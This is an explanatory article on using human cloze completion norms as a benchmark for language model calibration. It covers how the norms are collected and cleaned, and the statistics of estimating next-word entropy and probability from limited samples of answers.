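# Human Word-Prediction Norms as a Benchmark for Language Model Calibration

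## Two sources of next-word uncertainty, and what calibration means

Word-prediction norms are published datasets of many people's answers to the same unfinished texts. They come from the cloze task, which W. L. Taylor introduced in 1953 as a test of readability. In this task, people see a text with a word missing and supply the word. The texts in the norms are usually the beginnings of sentences or passages. Psychologists use the norms mainly to choose sentences for experiments on reading and listening. Researchers who study language models have since begun to use them too, because a language model also continues unfinished text, assigning a probability to every possible next word. When a model spreads its probabilities widely, it would be useful to know why.

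A language model can be uncertain about the next word for two reasons, which can be called model ignorance (error that better knowledge or learning would remove) and linguistic openness (uncertainty that exists because the context allows several continuations). Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, separate the two with a pair of prompts. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", little doubt should remain, and a model that divides its probability among several countries is missing a fact. After "Vänern is", dozens of continuations are natural, and a wide spread is correct. The machine-learning literature usually calls the two "epistemic" and "aleatoric" uncertainty, but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that researchers use each word for several different mathematical quantities, so the plainer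 terms are less ambiguous here.

### From a context to a distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. OLMo 2 1B, one of four models that Scheibner, Smith and Bialek studied in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), has a vocabulary of 100,278 distinct tokens, and its tokens average just under five characters each on web text. Given a context, the network computes a score for every token, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Suppose for now that every token is a whole word, so that the output is a next-word distribution.

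Take the sentence "She spread her toast with ___", and suppose that among the people whose language is at issue the next word is *butter* with probability 0.6, *jam* with 0.3 and *honey* with 0.1. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, −log p(word | context), as *Prediction in reading*, a review of research on predictability, defines it. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. *Butter* has a surprisal of 0.74 bits and *honey* 3.32. Entropy is the average surprisal of the whole distribution, with each word weighted by its own probability:

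H(p) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

For the toast sentence this is 1.30 bits. A context with only one possible next word has an entropy of 0.

A word's cloze probability is the share of people who complete a sentence with that word. If 57 of 100 people write *butter*, its cloze probability is 0.57, which is an estimate of the underlying 0.6. In the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, which covers 619 German sentences, all 201 people who saw "At night the streetlamp gives off bright ___" wrote *Licht* (light), so the word had a cloze probability of 1 and the sentence had an entropy of 0. The highest entropy in the database was 6.60 bits, about as much uncertainty as an even choice among 97 words.

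### Splitting a model's loss in two

Now let a model give the three words probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Next word | True probability p | Model probability q | Surprisal under p (bits) | Surprisal under q (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| jam | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| honey | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| Average, weighted by p | | | 1.30 | 1.42 |

The last figure is the cross-entropy, the average surprisal of someone who relies on q while words arrive according to p. Developers train language models by pushing this number down over an enormous body of text. It splits into two parts, because −log q equals −log p plus log(p/q):

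H(p, q) = −Σ p(w) log₂ q(w)

= −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) + Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)]

= H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the example, *butter* contributes +0.35 bits to it, while *jam* and *honey*, which the model overrates, contribute −0.12 and −0.10. The sum is about 0.13 bits (0.126 before rounding). The total is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are identical.

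The entropy term measures the openness of the context. It does not contain q, so no improvement to the model can change it. The divergence is zero for a model with the right distribution, so it measures the model's ignorance. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, call the divergence excess entropy and give an example where it makes up the whole loss. City councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and a reader must then say who feared violence. Every human reader answers that it was the councilmen, so the entropy is 0. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a cross-entropy of one bit, all of it due to ignorance.

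The spread of the model's own probabilities differs from both terms. The toast model's distribution has an entropy of 1.52 bits, which is more than the context warrants. A different model with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so it looks far more certain, but it is slightly further from the truth (a divergence of 0.15). Ignorance can either narrow or widen a model's distribution, so the spread alone is a poor guide to either source of uncertainty.

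For real text, p is always unknown. Suppose the next word is *butter*, and the model's loss on it is 1.32 bits. If the context allowed only *butter*, the entropy was 0 and the entire loss comes from the model's error. If the true probabilities were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the model's predictions matched them exactly and the entire loss comes from the uncertainty of the context. The observed word and loss are the same in both cases. Arora and Goyal conclude that nobody can divide the loss on a single word into these two parts "without asking humans".

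Collecting more text helps little, since most long contexts occur only once and so have only one recorded continuation. Averages over a whole corpus are more useful. Because the divergence cannot be negative, the lowest average loss that any model achieves is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses this bound and gets about 0.71 bits per byte for its data, but how far the true entropy lies below that is unknown. The entropy can also be estimated by extrapolation. Formulas that relate loss to model size and data include a constant that increasing either cannot reduce (1.61 in the formula for DeepMind's Chinchilla models). Arora and Goyal interpret this constant as the entropy of language, assuming that an infinitely large model with infinite data would learn the distribution perfectly.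 Even if that is right, the constant is one number for a whole corpus and does not give the uncertainty of the next word in the toast sentence.

### Irreducible for whom, and given what?

Irreducible entropy is the uncertainty left for a predictor that has the true next-word distribution for a specified population, given specified information. Its value depends on both the population and the information.

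How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on how much context the reader has. Suppose the toast sentence comes from longer passages. In half of them, an earlier line mentions a butter dish, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. In the other half, it mentions a row of jam jars, and they are 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15. A reader who sees only the last sentence faces the average of the two, which is the familiar 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with an entropy of 1.30 bits. A reader of the full passage faces 0.57 bits in one case and 1.41 in the other, or 0.99 on average. The difference of 0.31 bits is irreducible only for the reader who can't see the earlier line. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) derives the general rule that the best possible predictor with a shortened context has at least as much entropy as the best one with the full context, and that the difference equals the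 divergence between their distributions.

In real English, more context keeps reducing uncertainty over a surprisingly long range. Claude Shannon, who estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter, thought the reduction levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues used language models instead of people and found that the average loss per character on web text was still falling at around 10,000 characters. A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy, but three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, and the team also found weak statistical dependence between characters thousands of places apart without using any model. An estimate of the entropy of English therefore means little unless we know how much of the text the predictor sees. In the extreme case, an observer who knew which word the writer had already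 chosen would have no uncertainty at all.

Statisticians have made the same point about prediction in general. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes two classes that overlap when a predictor has one measurement of each object but separate completely when it has two. It concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are not "absolute notions". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes this precise in a theorem. It constructs one bit of uncertainty that no amount of data from the usual source reduces, but that a single observation obtained another way removes. Whether an uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which further observations are allowed.

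Next-word uncertainty also varies between populations. Children complete sentences with more idiosyncratic words than adults do, and according to *Sentence-final completion norms for 2925 Mexican Spanish sentence contexts* this affects entropy more than the cloze probability of particular words. Bautista and Martin (2026), in *Not that cloze*, report that how tightly a sentence constrains its ending varies with the language and with which language is dominant in a bilingual reader. Scheibner and colleagues also found differences between written sources, with much higher model losses on poetry than on Wikipedia or general web text, though they could not tell whether the poems themselves or the models' limited training on poetry caused this. There is no reason to expect eight-year-olds, food writers and people who write web pages to share one right distribution for the toast sentence.

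### Two things that "calibrated" can mean

People often call a model calibrated when its probabilities can be taken literally. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that this description covers two different properties, and that published definitions are often vague enough to fit both.

In one sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its top answer is right. Among all the cases in which it gives that answer a probability of 0.9, for example, the answer should be right 90% of the time, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence. This is a property of groups of cases and implies nothing about any single case. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and the frequency of being right. ECE is misleading when several answers are right.

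The other is calibration to human uncertainty, a notion that Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* for programs that sort texts into categories. It applies to each input x separately and to every possible answer c, not only the favorite:

Pr(a person answers c | x) = the model's probability of c given x

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, applied the definition to language models. A model meets it on the toast sentence if it gives *butter* 0.6, *jam* 0.3 and *honey* 0.1. Any deviation from these probabilities counts as an error, even if errors on other sentences cancel it out.

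A model can be calibrated without giving the right probabilities. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with coins. A predictor that gives heads a 50% chance may be looking at a fair coin, or at one of two coins with opposite biases without being able to tell which. Over many such tosses, heads come up half the time in either case, so the predictor is calibrated in both, but its probability is right only for the fair coin. Ordinary calibration therefore can't show whether a predictor is uncertain because the outcome is open or because it lacks information.

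### Why repeated answers look like the missing measurement

A second, independent answer to the same question helps distinguish ambiguity in the question from a model's ignorance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates this with X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. If every scan is truly ambiguous, two doctors judging independently will disagree on about half of them. If every scan is clear but the model cannot read it, the doctors will always agree. With only one doctor's judgment per scan, the records would look the same in both cases.

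Suppose that in many contexts a model gives the possible next words the probabilities from the toast example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If people's answers to each context follow those proportions, two people completing the same context will match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46% of the time. If each context instead has one ending that everyone gives but the model can't identify, they will match every time. Over a large group of contexts, two answers per context are enough to detect the difference. Forty or a hundred answers begin to show the distribution for a single context, which is the p that the cross-entropy identity requires and that a corpus does not supply. Existing norms contain enough answers for this. *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (Peelle, Miller and colleagues, 2020), for instance, has at least 100 per sentence. The entropy of p, estimated from these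 answers, should show how open a context is, and comparing p with q should show the model's ignorance.

That conclusion assumes that there are enough answers, that the answers reflect people's expectations, and that the people know what can be known.

The number of answers matters most for improbable words. A word with a true probability of 0.01 will be absent from a sample of 40 answers about two times in three, and the norms then record its probability as zero. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) estimates that measuring the difference in probability between two improbable words would take many millions of participants.

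Expectations are harder to infer because nobody observes them directly. Treating 100 answers as 100 draws from one distribution assumes that a person who gives *butter* a 60% chance will write it about six times in ten. But Peelle and colleagues asked for a "best guess", which for that person is always *butter*. If all 100 participants had the same expectations and followed the instruction strictly, the norms would show no uncertainty. There is some evidence that people's answers differ from actual text. In a 2011 study that *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) describes, Smith and Levy found that people's completions were more concrete, more familiar and more closely related to the context than word frequencies on the web would suggest. Ilia and Aziz, who treat the answers as draws from a single distribution, acknowledge that they cannot easily verify this assumption, since participants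 may differ in background and perspective.

The spread of participants' answers shows how uncertain the next word is to them. It measures irreducible entropy only under the assumption that they bring all the knowledge a better-informed predictor could use. Many readers will not have that knowledge for a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace, which is Oh and Linzen's example.

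## How word-prediction norms are collected and cleaned

For his readability test, Taylor deleted words from a passage at random and had readers fill the blanks, reasoning that a readable passage is one whose missing words people can restore. The name "cloze" comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. Matuschak (2022), in notes on Taylor's 1953 paper, stresses that the deletions had to be mechanical. In an ordinary sentence-completion test, an examiner chooses the blanks to check whether a pupil knows particular facts. Mechanical deletion makes the score depend more on the passage. *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"* (Taylor, 1956) reported that the method also worked in Korean and with spoken material, and could gauge the "entropy" of prose.

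Psychologists who study prediction changed Taylor's procedure. His readers could see the words on both sides of a blank, but participants in modern norming studies usually see only the words before it. Researchers also now keep every answer, whether or not it matches the original word. In most studies, they went back to choosing which words to blank out.

*Completion norms for 329 sentence contexts* (Bloom and Fischler, 1980) was published because earlier experimenters had either collected private norms or relied on intuition about which words a sentence made likely, so nobody could compare results across experiments. Bloom and Fischler wrote 120 contexts meant to range from highly constraining to very open. They then wrote further sets meant to have one very probable answer and at least one sensible alternative, often choosing the answer first and writing the sentence to fit. Groups of about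 100 students filled in printed booklets. Of those given "He mailed the letter without a ___", 99% answered *stamp*. The instructions told students to "write down the word that first occurs to you as a likely end" and ruled out proper names, contractions and hyphenated words. They also asked students to avoid repetitions, so an answer to one sentence could affect the answer to another.

### One study from start to finish

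The norms of Peelle and colleagues cover more sentences than any other set described here, and were collected in much the same way, with online participants. The team began with 615 target words. For each one, they tried to write at least two sentences that made the word easy to predict and two that made it hard, judging the difficulty by intuition. The sentences were eight to ten words long, and at least two people checked each one. The team then removed the last word of each sentence. The targets were not used after that, and the norms contain whatever participants wrote.

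Participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $0.75 for each list of 50 sentences. They could complete as many of the 62 lists as they liked. The team excluded six people whose native language was not English, leaving 303. The average participant completed about 21 lists, or more than 1,000 sentences. Each sentence therefore has over 100 answers from different people, but the same 303 people produced all 326,673 answers, so one person's habit of giving odd or very common words can show up in a large part of the dataset.

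Some researchers ask participants for the most likely word and others for the first word that comes to mind. Peelle and colleagues' summary describes the response as a "best guess", but their written instruction asked for "the first word that comes to mind, not the most interesting response". The worry about everyone writing *butter* therefore applies less than it would under a strict best-guess instruction. *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* (Luke and Christianson, 2016) came closer to a strict best-guess instruction with "Please type the word that you think will come next." How a person gets from an expectation to a typed word is a separate problem under either wording.

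Nearly all studies collect one answer per person. In *Filling the gap*, Frade, Santi and Raposo (2023) instead asked for up to three words per European Portuguese sentence, and participants gave 2.37 on average. The most common word for each sentence had an average share of 0.58 among first answers and 0.33 among all answers pooled, although it was the same word in both counts for 87% of the sentences. The share fell mostly because each person's answers had to be different words, so if everyone gave three, no word could have more than a third of the total. Pooled answers show which words people consider possible, but their proportions cannot be used as next-word probabilities.

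Most participants type their answers. For part of the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, people instead heard the beginning of a sentence, had 3.5 seconds to say the last word into a microphone, and then typed what they had said. The typed word differed from the spoken one in 0.24% of cases on average, so the researchers used the typed answers. They pooled these with answers from people who had read the sentences, because the two versions gave very similar results.

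Once the answers are clean, each word's probability is simply the proportion of answers that gave it. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", Peelle and colleagues obtained *hive* 0.43, *swarm* 0.19, *bee* 0.09 and *nest* 0.08, followed by rarer words, with an entropy of 2.66 bits. For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something ___", *sour* had a probability of 0.94 and the entropy was 0.48 bits.

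### Deciding which answers are the same word

Before counting the answers, researchers have to decide which spellings to treat as the same answer. Peelle and colleagues first tried automatic correction, but it missed many errors, so they went through the answers by hand. They made 3,334 replacements, which changed about 1% of the answers but affected more than half of the sentences. For example, one participant ended "The hunter took the antlers from the dead ___" with *deet*, and the team changed it to *deer*.

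That correction depends on the sentence. de Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023), in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences*, used a program that picks corrections by word frequency and the number of letters changed. It changed 3.95% of their participants' words. Such a program does not use the context to choose between *deer* and *feet*, *meet* or *deep*, which are all one letter away from *deet*. But anyone can rerun it and get the same result, while a human corrector's judgment is harder to repeat. De Varda and colleagues published a record of every change, and Peelle and colleagues published their list of replacements.

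Merging singular and plural forms has a larger effect than correcting typing errors, because both forms can be common. The Munich team found 2,175 answers, about 2.5% of the total, that were singular or plural variants of another answer to the same sentence. By default, they convert these to the more frequent form. For example, after "Many children ran through the ___", *streets* becomes *street*.

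Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 people had written *street* and 10 had written *streets*. Merging them raises the top answer from 0.30 to 0.40. It also lowers the entropy of the sentence, whatever the other 60 people wrote. If two answers have shares a and b, merging them reduces the entropy by

(a + b) · h(a / (a + b)), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

The function h is the entropy of a choice between two options, so the formula multiplies the uncertainty about which of the two forms a person will use by the share of people who use either one. Here the reduction is 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.32 bits. It would have been 0.40 bits if the 40 people had split evenly between the two forms.

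For the sentence about bees, Peelle and colleagues treated *bee hive*, *beehive* and the misspelling *behive* as one answer, but they kept *beehive* (0.04) separate from *hive* (0.43). A researcher who cared only about meaning might combine *beehive* and *hive*, which would raise the top answer's share to 0.47 and lower the entropy from 2.66 to about 2.46 bits.

Whether to merge variants of a word depends on what the norms are for. Peelle and colleagues were preparing experiments on speech perception, so they decided doubtful cases by how similar the words sound. A language model, however, assigns separate probabilities to *street* and *streets*, and merging the human answers removes the uncertainty about which form comes next. A model with exactly the right probabilities would then look too uncertain unless researchers merged its probabilities in the same way. The Munich database keeps the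 original forms beside the merged ones, so users can undo the merging. Bloom and Fischler printed "LIGHT(S)" with a single probability of 0.89, so readers can't tell how many students wrote each form.

Researchers also delete some answers. Frade and colleagues removed words that they judged impossible in the context, such as *sister* at the end of "Mom asked him for help slicing the ___". By default, the Munich team excludes 987 grammatical errors, as well as empty and multi-word answers. Bautista and Martin kept invalid answers in their calculations, and Peelle and colleagues list "No response" as a completion of the bee sentence, with a share of 0.01. These rules affect few answers, but mostly rare ones, so they strongly affect the low-probability end of the distribution. Invalid answers can be hard to identify. When students completed "The compost enriched the ___" with *soup* and *mind*,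 Bloom and Fischler could not tell whether the students had misunderstood or were being creative, and the sentence did not appear in their norms.

Turning counts into proportions can also involve a choice, because a word that no participant wrote gets a probability of zero, which has no logarithm. De Varda and colleagues avoided this by adding one to the count of every word and adding the number of distinct answers to the total. If 80 people give 20 distinct answers to a context, a word that nobody wrote gets 1/100, and a word that 40 people wrote drops from 0.50 to 0.41. The adjustment therefore makes the most common answer look less dominant than it was in the data.

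### Every word of a passage, or the last word of a sentence

Luke and Christianson built the Provo Corpus using a different design from the sentence norms. They took 55 short passages, averaging 50 words each, from news articles, popular science magazines and fiction. A participant saw the first word of a passage and typed a guess at the second, then saw the first two words and guessed the third, and so on to the end. Each of the 470 participants, all from Brigham Young University, completed five passages. This gave about 40 answers for each of 2,689 words. The procedure resembles how a language model processes running text, since every guess draws on all the preceding words and the true word then becomes part of the context.

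De Varda and colleagues also tested every position after the first word, but in 205 separate sentences taken from earlier reading experiments. They cut the sentences into 1,726 fragments, divided these at random among eight lists and showed them in random order. Each list contained about one fragment per sentence on average, so most answers came from people who had not followed the sentence word by word.

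Designs that test one chosen position give the researcher much more control. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) describes a set by Brothers and Kuperberg in which each of 216 target words appears after three different contexts. About 91% of participants predicted the target in the first kind of context, 20% in the second and 1% in the third. An experimenter can then measure the effect of predictability while keeping the word the same.

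| Dataset | Language | Contexts | Answers per context | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and Fischler | English | 329 sentences, last word | about 100 | written for the purpose |
| Luke and Christianson (Provo) | English | 2,689 words in 55 passages | about 40 (19–43) | news, popular science, fiction |
| Peelle and colleagues | English | 3,085 sentences, last word | at least 100 | written for the purpose |
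| Brothers and Kuperberg, in *Clozing the Gap* | English | 216 triplets, one target word each | about 90 | written for the purpose |
| de Varda and colleagues | English | 1,726 fragments of 205 sentences | about 80 | sentences from reading experiments |
| Frade and colleagues | European Portuguese | 807 sentences, last word | about 25 or 30 | written for the purpose |
| *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* | German | 619 sentences, last word | 48–205 | written for the purpose, partly spoken |
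| Bautista and Martin | French and Spanish | 330 sentences, final noun | 20 per group of speakers | adapted or written for the purpose |

*Sentence-final completion norms for 2925 Mexican Spanish sentence contexts* reports responses from 1,470 adults and covers almost as many sentences as the norms of Peelle and colleagues. More than 1,200 of its sentences were adapted from older norms, including Bloom and Fischler's, after proverbs and references to Thanksgiving were dropped. Bautista and Martin, whose norms appeared in October 2026, also reused earlier material. The datasets therefore overlap, and a result that holds in several of them may partly reflect the same sentences in translation.

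When researchers write the sentences for a norming study, they choose the mix of tight and open contexts, so the norms can show how people complete those sentences but not how open ordinary text is. In Bloom and Fischler's second group of sentences, 59% of contexts had a favorite answer with a probability of at least 0.70, because the two researchers had set out to write such sentences. A model's average error on norms like these describes its performance on the mix the researchers chose.

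The blank at the end also gives participants information that a language model usually lacks. Bloom and Fischler typed a period after it, so students knew that one more word would finish the sentence. After "She spread her toast with", a writer might well continue with *some* or *a*, and a model should give those words some probability. A participant who has to finish the sentence in one word can't use them. Bautista and Martin's norms depart even further from a next-word distribution. Their participants could write a phrase such as "a cow", but the researchers extracted only the first noun, so the published proportions count *cow* and leave out the article that came next in the sentence.

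Passages give a better picture of ordinary text, and in the Provo passages highly predictable words were rare. Luke and Christianson called a word highly predictable if more than 67% of participants guessed it. Only about 5% of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and about 19% of function words (such as prepositions and pronouns) met that threshold. On average, 13% of participants guessed a given content word correctly. Adjectives were the hardest to guess, at 7%, plausibly because a sentence can usually do without them. The word actually in the text was the most common guess for 21% of content words and 40% of function words.

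These figures cover only the words that authors chose, so they understate how often people agree with one another. If 80% of participants expect one word and the author uses another, the author's word counts as unpredictable even though most participants agreed. Highly predictable words made up 11% of all words in the passages, so more than 67% of people must have given the same answer in at least 11% of contexts. Luke and Christianson also required an exact match in spelling, so *street* counted as wrong if the author had written *streets*. When the next word was a noun or a verb, 72% of guesses were the same part of speech.

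Predictability also rose over the course of a sentence and from one sentence to the next within a passage. Norms that test only the last word of a sentence therefore measure prediction where that sentence provides the most context, and norms made of isolated sentences leave out the context that earlier sentences would provide. Even the longest Provo passage has only 62 words, or roughly 350 characters, while Scheibner and colleagues found that language models were still benefiting from additional context at around 10,000 characters.

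A language model tested on published passages may have been trained on them. It could then give the author's next word a very high probability from memory, even where people's guesses vary widely. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) preferred the sentences of Peelle and colleagues partly because these were unlikely to be in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models they studied. But Peelle and colleagues put their sentences and the answers on a public website in 2020, so models trained since then may have been trained on both.

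## How many answers are needed for a reliable distribution

Even after cleaning, the answers are only a sample. If Peelle and colleagues had recruited a different 303 people, the proportions in their norms would have changed slightly, so no comparison with a language model can be more exact than the norms.

Statisticians calculate the likely size of such differences by treating each answer as an independent draw from a fixed distribution p. The word counts then follow a multinomial distribution, which extends coin tossing to more than two outcomes. Participants can have different expectations. If researchers pick people at random from a population and take one answer from each, p is the overall distribution for that population. If they recruit only students, p is the distribution for students.

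For a word with true probability p, the share of N answers that it receives has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

When a word's true probability is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.08 with 40 answers and 0.05 with 100. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true value, so an estimate from 100 answers will usually be between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Jacobs and Grobol regard 100 answers per sentence as enough for reliable cloze probabilities, which is reasonable for a sentence's most common answer. But for a word with a probability of 0.01, the standard error with 100 answers is also 0.01.

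Averaging over many sentences reduces these errors, though by less than the number of sentences suggests if the same people completed all of them.

### Words that nobody gave

A word that nobody gives can still have a probability well above zero. If a word has probability p, the chance that none of N people gives it is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 7% with 40 answers and 3% with 100, so a model that assigns 2% to a word missing from the norms may be right.

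There may also be many such words. Suppose 100 people complete a fairly open sentence. Seven words receive 40, 20, 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2 answers, and twelve more receive one each. During their wartime codebreaking, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate of the chance that the next person will give a word that isn't on the list. It is the number of words given exactly once divided by the number of answers, which is 12% here. The estimate works because each answer can be treated as if it were the new one and compared with the other 99. For 12 of the 100 answers, the word doesn't occur among the others, so a new participant should give an unlisted word about 12% of the time.

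The estimate has its own sampling error. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) derives a formula for this error, which gives about 3.5 percentage points for the sentence above. The paper also shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.61/N for N answers, so the typical error is at most about 8 points with 100 answers and 12 points with 40. The error is largest when the possible words are equally likely and slightly outnumber the answers.

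Good–Turing estimation gives the total probability of the missing words without identifying them. That is already useful for judging a model, which could put 12% of its probability on words absent from these norms and still be correct. To calculate a surprisal for a particular missing word, researchers need smoothing, an adjustment like the one de Varda and colleagues made by adding one to every count. The formula in *Clozing the Gap* is

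(count + 1)/(N + V)

where V sets how much probability goes to unseen words. Nair and Oh, who wrote the paper, tried values from 50 to 2,000 and settled on 200, because it gave the best predictions of reading times. The margin was tiny, and any of the values would have done about as well. But with 40 answers and V at 200, a word that all 40 people gave drops from 1 to 0.17. This does little harm when the aim is to predict reading times, since the order of the words stays the same. As an estimate of p it is far off. A gentler method for the sentence above would multiply every observed share by 0.88 and reserve the remaining 12% for everything else.

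Nair and Oh also measured how much detail a small sample loses. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had predicted reading times better than human norms on four of their six measures. It lost this advantage when they drew only as many words from it for each context as there were human answers and computed its probabilities from those counts. Some of the apparent weakness of human norms therefore comes from having only 40 to 90 answers per context, rather than from the participants' expectations.

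### Why raw counts make contexts look less open

The simplest way to estimate a context's entropy is to put the observed share of each answer into the entropy formula, but the result is too low on average. Suppose two words are equally likely, so the true entropy is 1 bit, and a researcher asks two people. Half the time they give the same word and the estimate is 0 bits; otherwise they give different words and it is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore half a bit.

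Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove the general result with the same identity that split a model's loss into entropy and divergence. Call the observed shares p̂. Then

H(p̂) = H(p̂, p) − KL(p̂‖p)

Over many samples the observed shares are right on average, so the cross-entropy term averages H(p). That leaves

average H(p̂) = H(p) − average KL(p̂‖p)

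The divergence cannot be negative. The raw estimate is therefore too low by exactly the average divergence of a sample from the distribution it came from. When N is large, this is close to (K − 1)/2N, where K is the number of possible words. The unit here is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back:

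corrected entropy = raw entropy + (K − 1)/(2N ln 2)

For the toast sentence with 100 answers, the correction is 0.014 bits, which hardly matters. The average sentence in the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* has 29 different words among its 138 answers, so its correction is about 0.14 bits. One sentence's answers include 129 different words, and since no sentence has more than 205 answers, its correction is at least 0.45 bits. Even these corrections are probably too small, because K should count every possible word and researchers know only how many they have observed.

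Sample size also limits raw entropy, which can't exceed log₂ N for N answers and reaches that value only when every answer is different. The limit is 5.3 bits for 40 answers and 6.6 for 100, so raw entropy from either sample will be too low if the true entropy is 7 bits.

Most of the shortfall comes from words missing from the sample. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with 1,000 possible outcomes, most of them rare. Only 141 outcomes appeared. The other 859 had a combined probability of less than 5%, but they caused most of the error in the entropy estimate. Rare outcomes have high surprisal, so even a few percent of probability spread across hundreds of them adds a lot to the entropy.

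The Chao–Shen estimator deals with missing words more directly. It starts from the Good–Turing estimate and defines the coverage C as 1 minus the share of answers given only once. The entropy is then

−Σ C p̂ log₂(C p̂) / [1 − (1 − C p̂)^N]

summed over the observed words. Multiplying by C lowers the observed shares to make room for the unseen words. The denominator is the chance that a word of that probability would turn up at all in N answers. If a word had only a 60% chance of appearing, dividing by 0.6 makes it stand in for similar words that did not appear. For the illustrative sentence with twelve one-off answers, the raw entropy is 2.89 bits, the Miller–Madow estimate is 3.02 and the Chao–Shen estimate is 3.25.

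In one simulation, Arora and colleagues sampled from 100 outcomes whose probabilities fell with rank, much as word frequencies do. The Chao–Shen entropy estimator had the smallest error with 10, 100 and 1,000 draws. On real word frequencies, a Bayesian method by Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek (NSB) generally did best once samples reached about 10,000. Bastos and Montalvão found that when there were fewer draws than outcomes, Chao–Shen, their own estimator and one based on linear programming clearly outperformed Miller–Madow. Neither team tested cloze answers, but 100 answers to an open sentence are a similar case.

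The choice of estimator can change a study's findings. Arora and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of how strongly the grammatical gender of nouns is associated with the adjectives that modify them. For Italian, the association was 20.0% of its possible maximum with raw counts and 11.4% with NSB. For language models, the main danger is wrongly concluding that a model is too uncertain. The Munich norms report raw-count entropy, and a model with exactly the right distribution would have higher entropy than the reported value, most noticeably in open contexts.

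### When entropy estimates stop moving

*Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?* (Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle, 2026) examined how many answers are needed before further answers stop changing the entropy. The study used all 3,085 English sentences from Peelle and colleagues and the 476 Munich sentences with at least 100 answers.

For each sentence, they shuffled the answers into 1,000 random orders. They recalculated the raw entropy after each answer in every order, then averaged the 1,000 curves. At each step, they measured the slope of the average curve over the preceding five answers. A sentence counted as stable once the slope had stayed below 0.005 bits per answer for three steps in a row, and the first of these steps was its convergence point.

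| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 3,085 | 476 |
| Average answers per sentence | 104 | 158 |
| Sentences that became stable | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Answers by which 80% of these were stable | 71 | 94 |
| Answers by which 90% of these were stable | 81 | 111 |
| Average answers needed, entropy below 1 bit | 21 | 19 |
| Average answers needed, entropy above 2.5 bits | 67 | 87 |

The researchers conclude that about 100 answers are generally enough in English and about 120 in German. They also suggest collecting more answers for sentences whose distributions remain unstable. This is sensible because an open sentence needed about three times as many answers as a tightly constrained one in English, and four to five times as many in German.

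They asked how many answers give "stable and unbiased" estimates, but the stopping rule tests only for stability. Suppose the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as the Miller–Madow formula implies. The average estimate after N answers is then H − c/N, where c is a constant, and its slope is c/N². The remaining bias, c/N, is therefore N times the slope. For a sentence that becomes stable at 81 answers, this is 81 × 0.005, or about 0.4 bits. At 111 answers it is almost 0.6 bits, and at 20 it is 0.1. The curve looks flat because each new answer adds little, but the effect of many more answers would add up.

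If a sentence's distribution became stable at 81 answers, its estimated entropy would still be about 0.3 bits too low with all 104. If the context allows many rare words, the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/N, where N is the number of answers, and the shortfall is larger.

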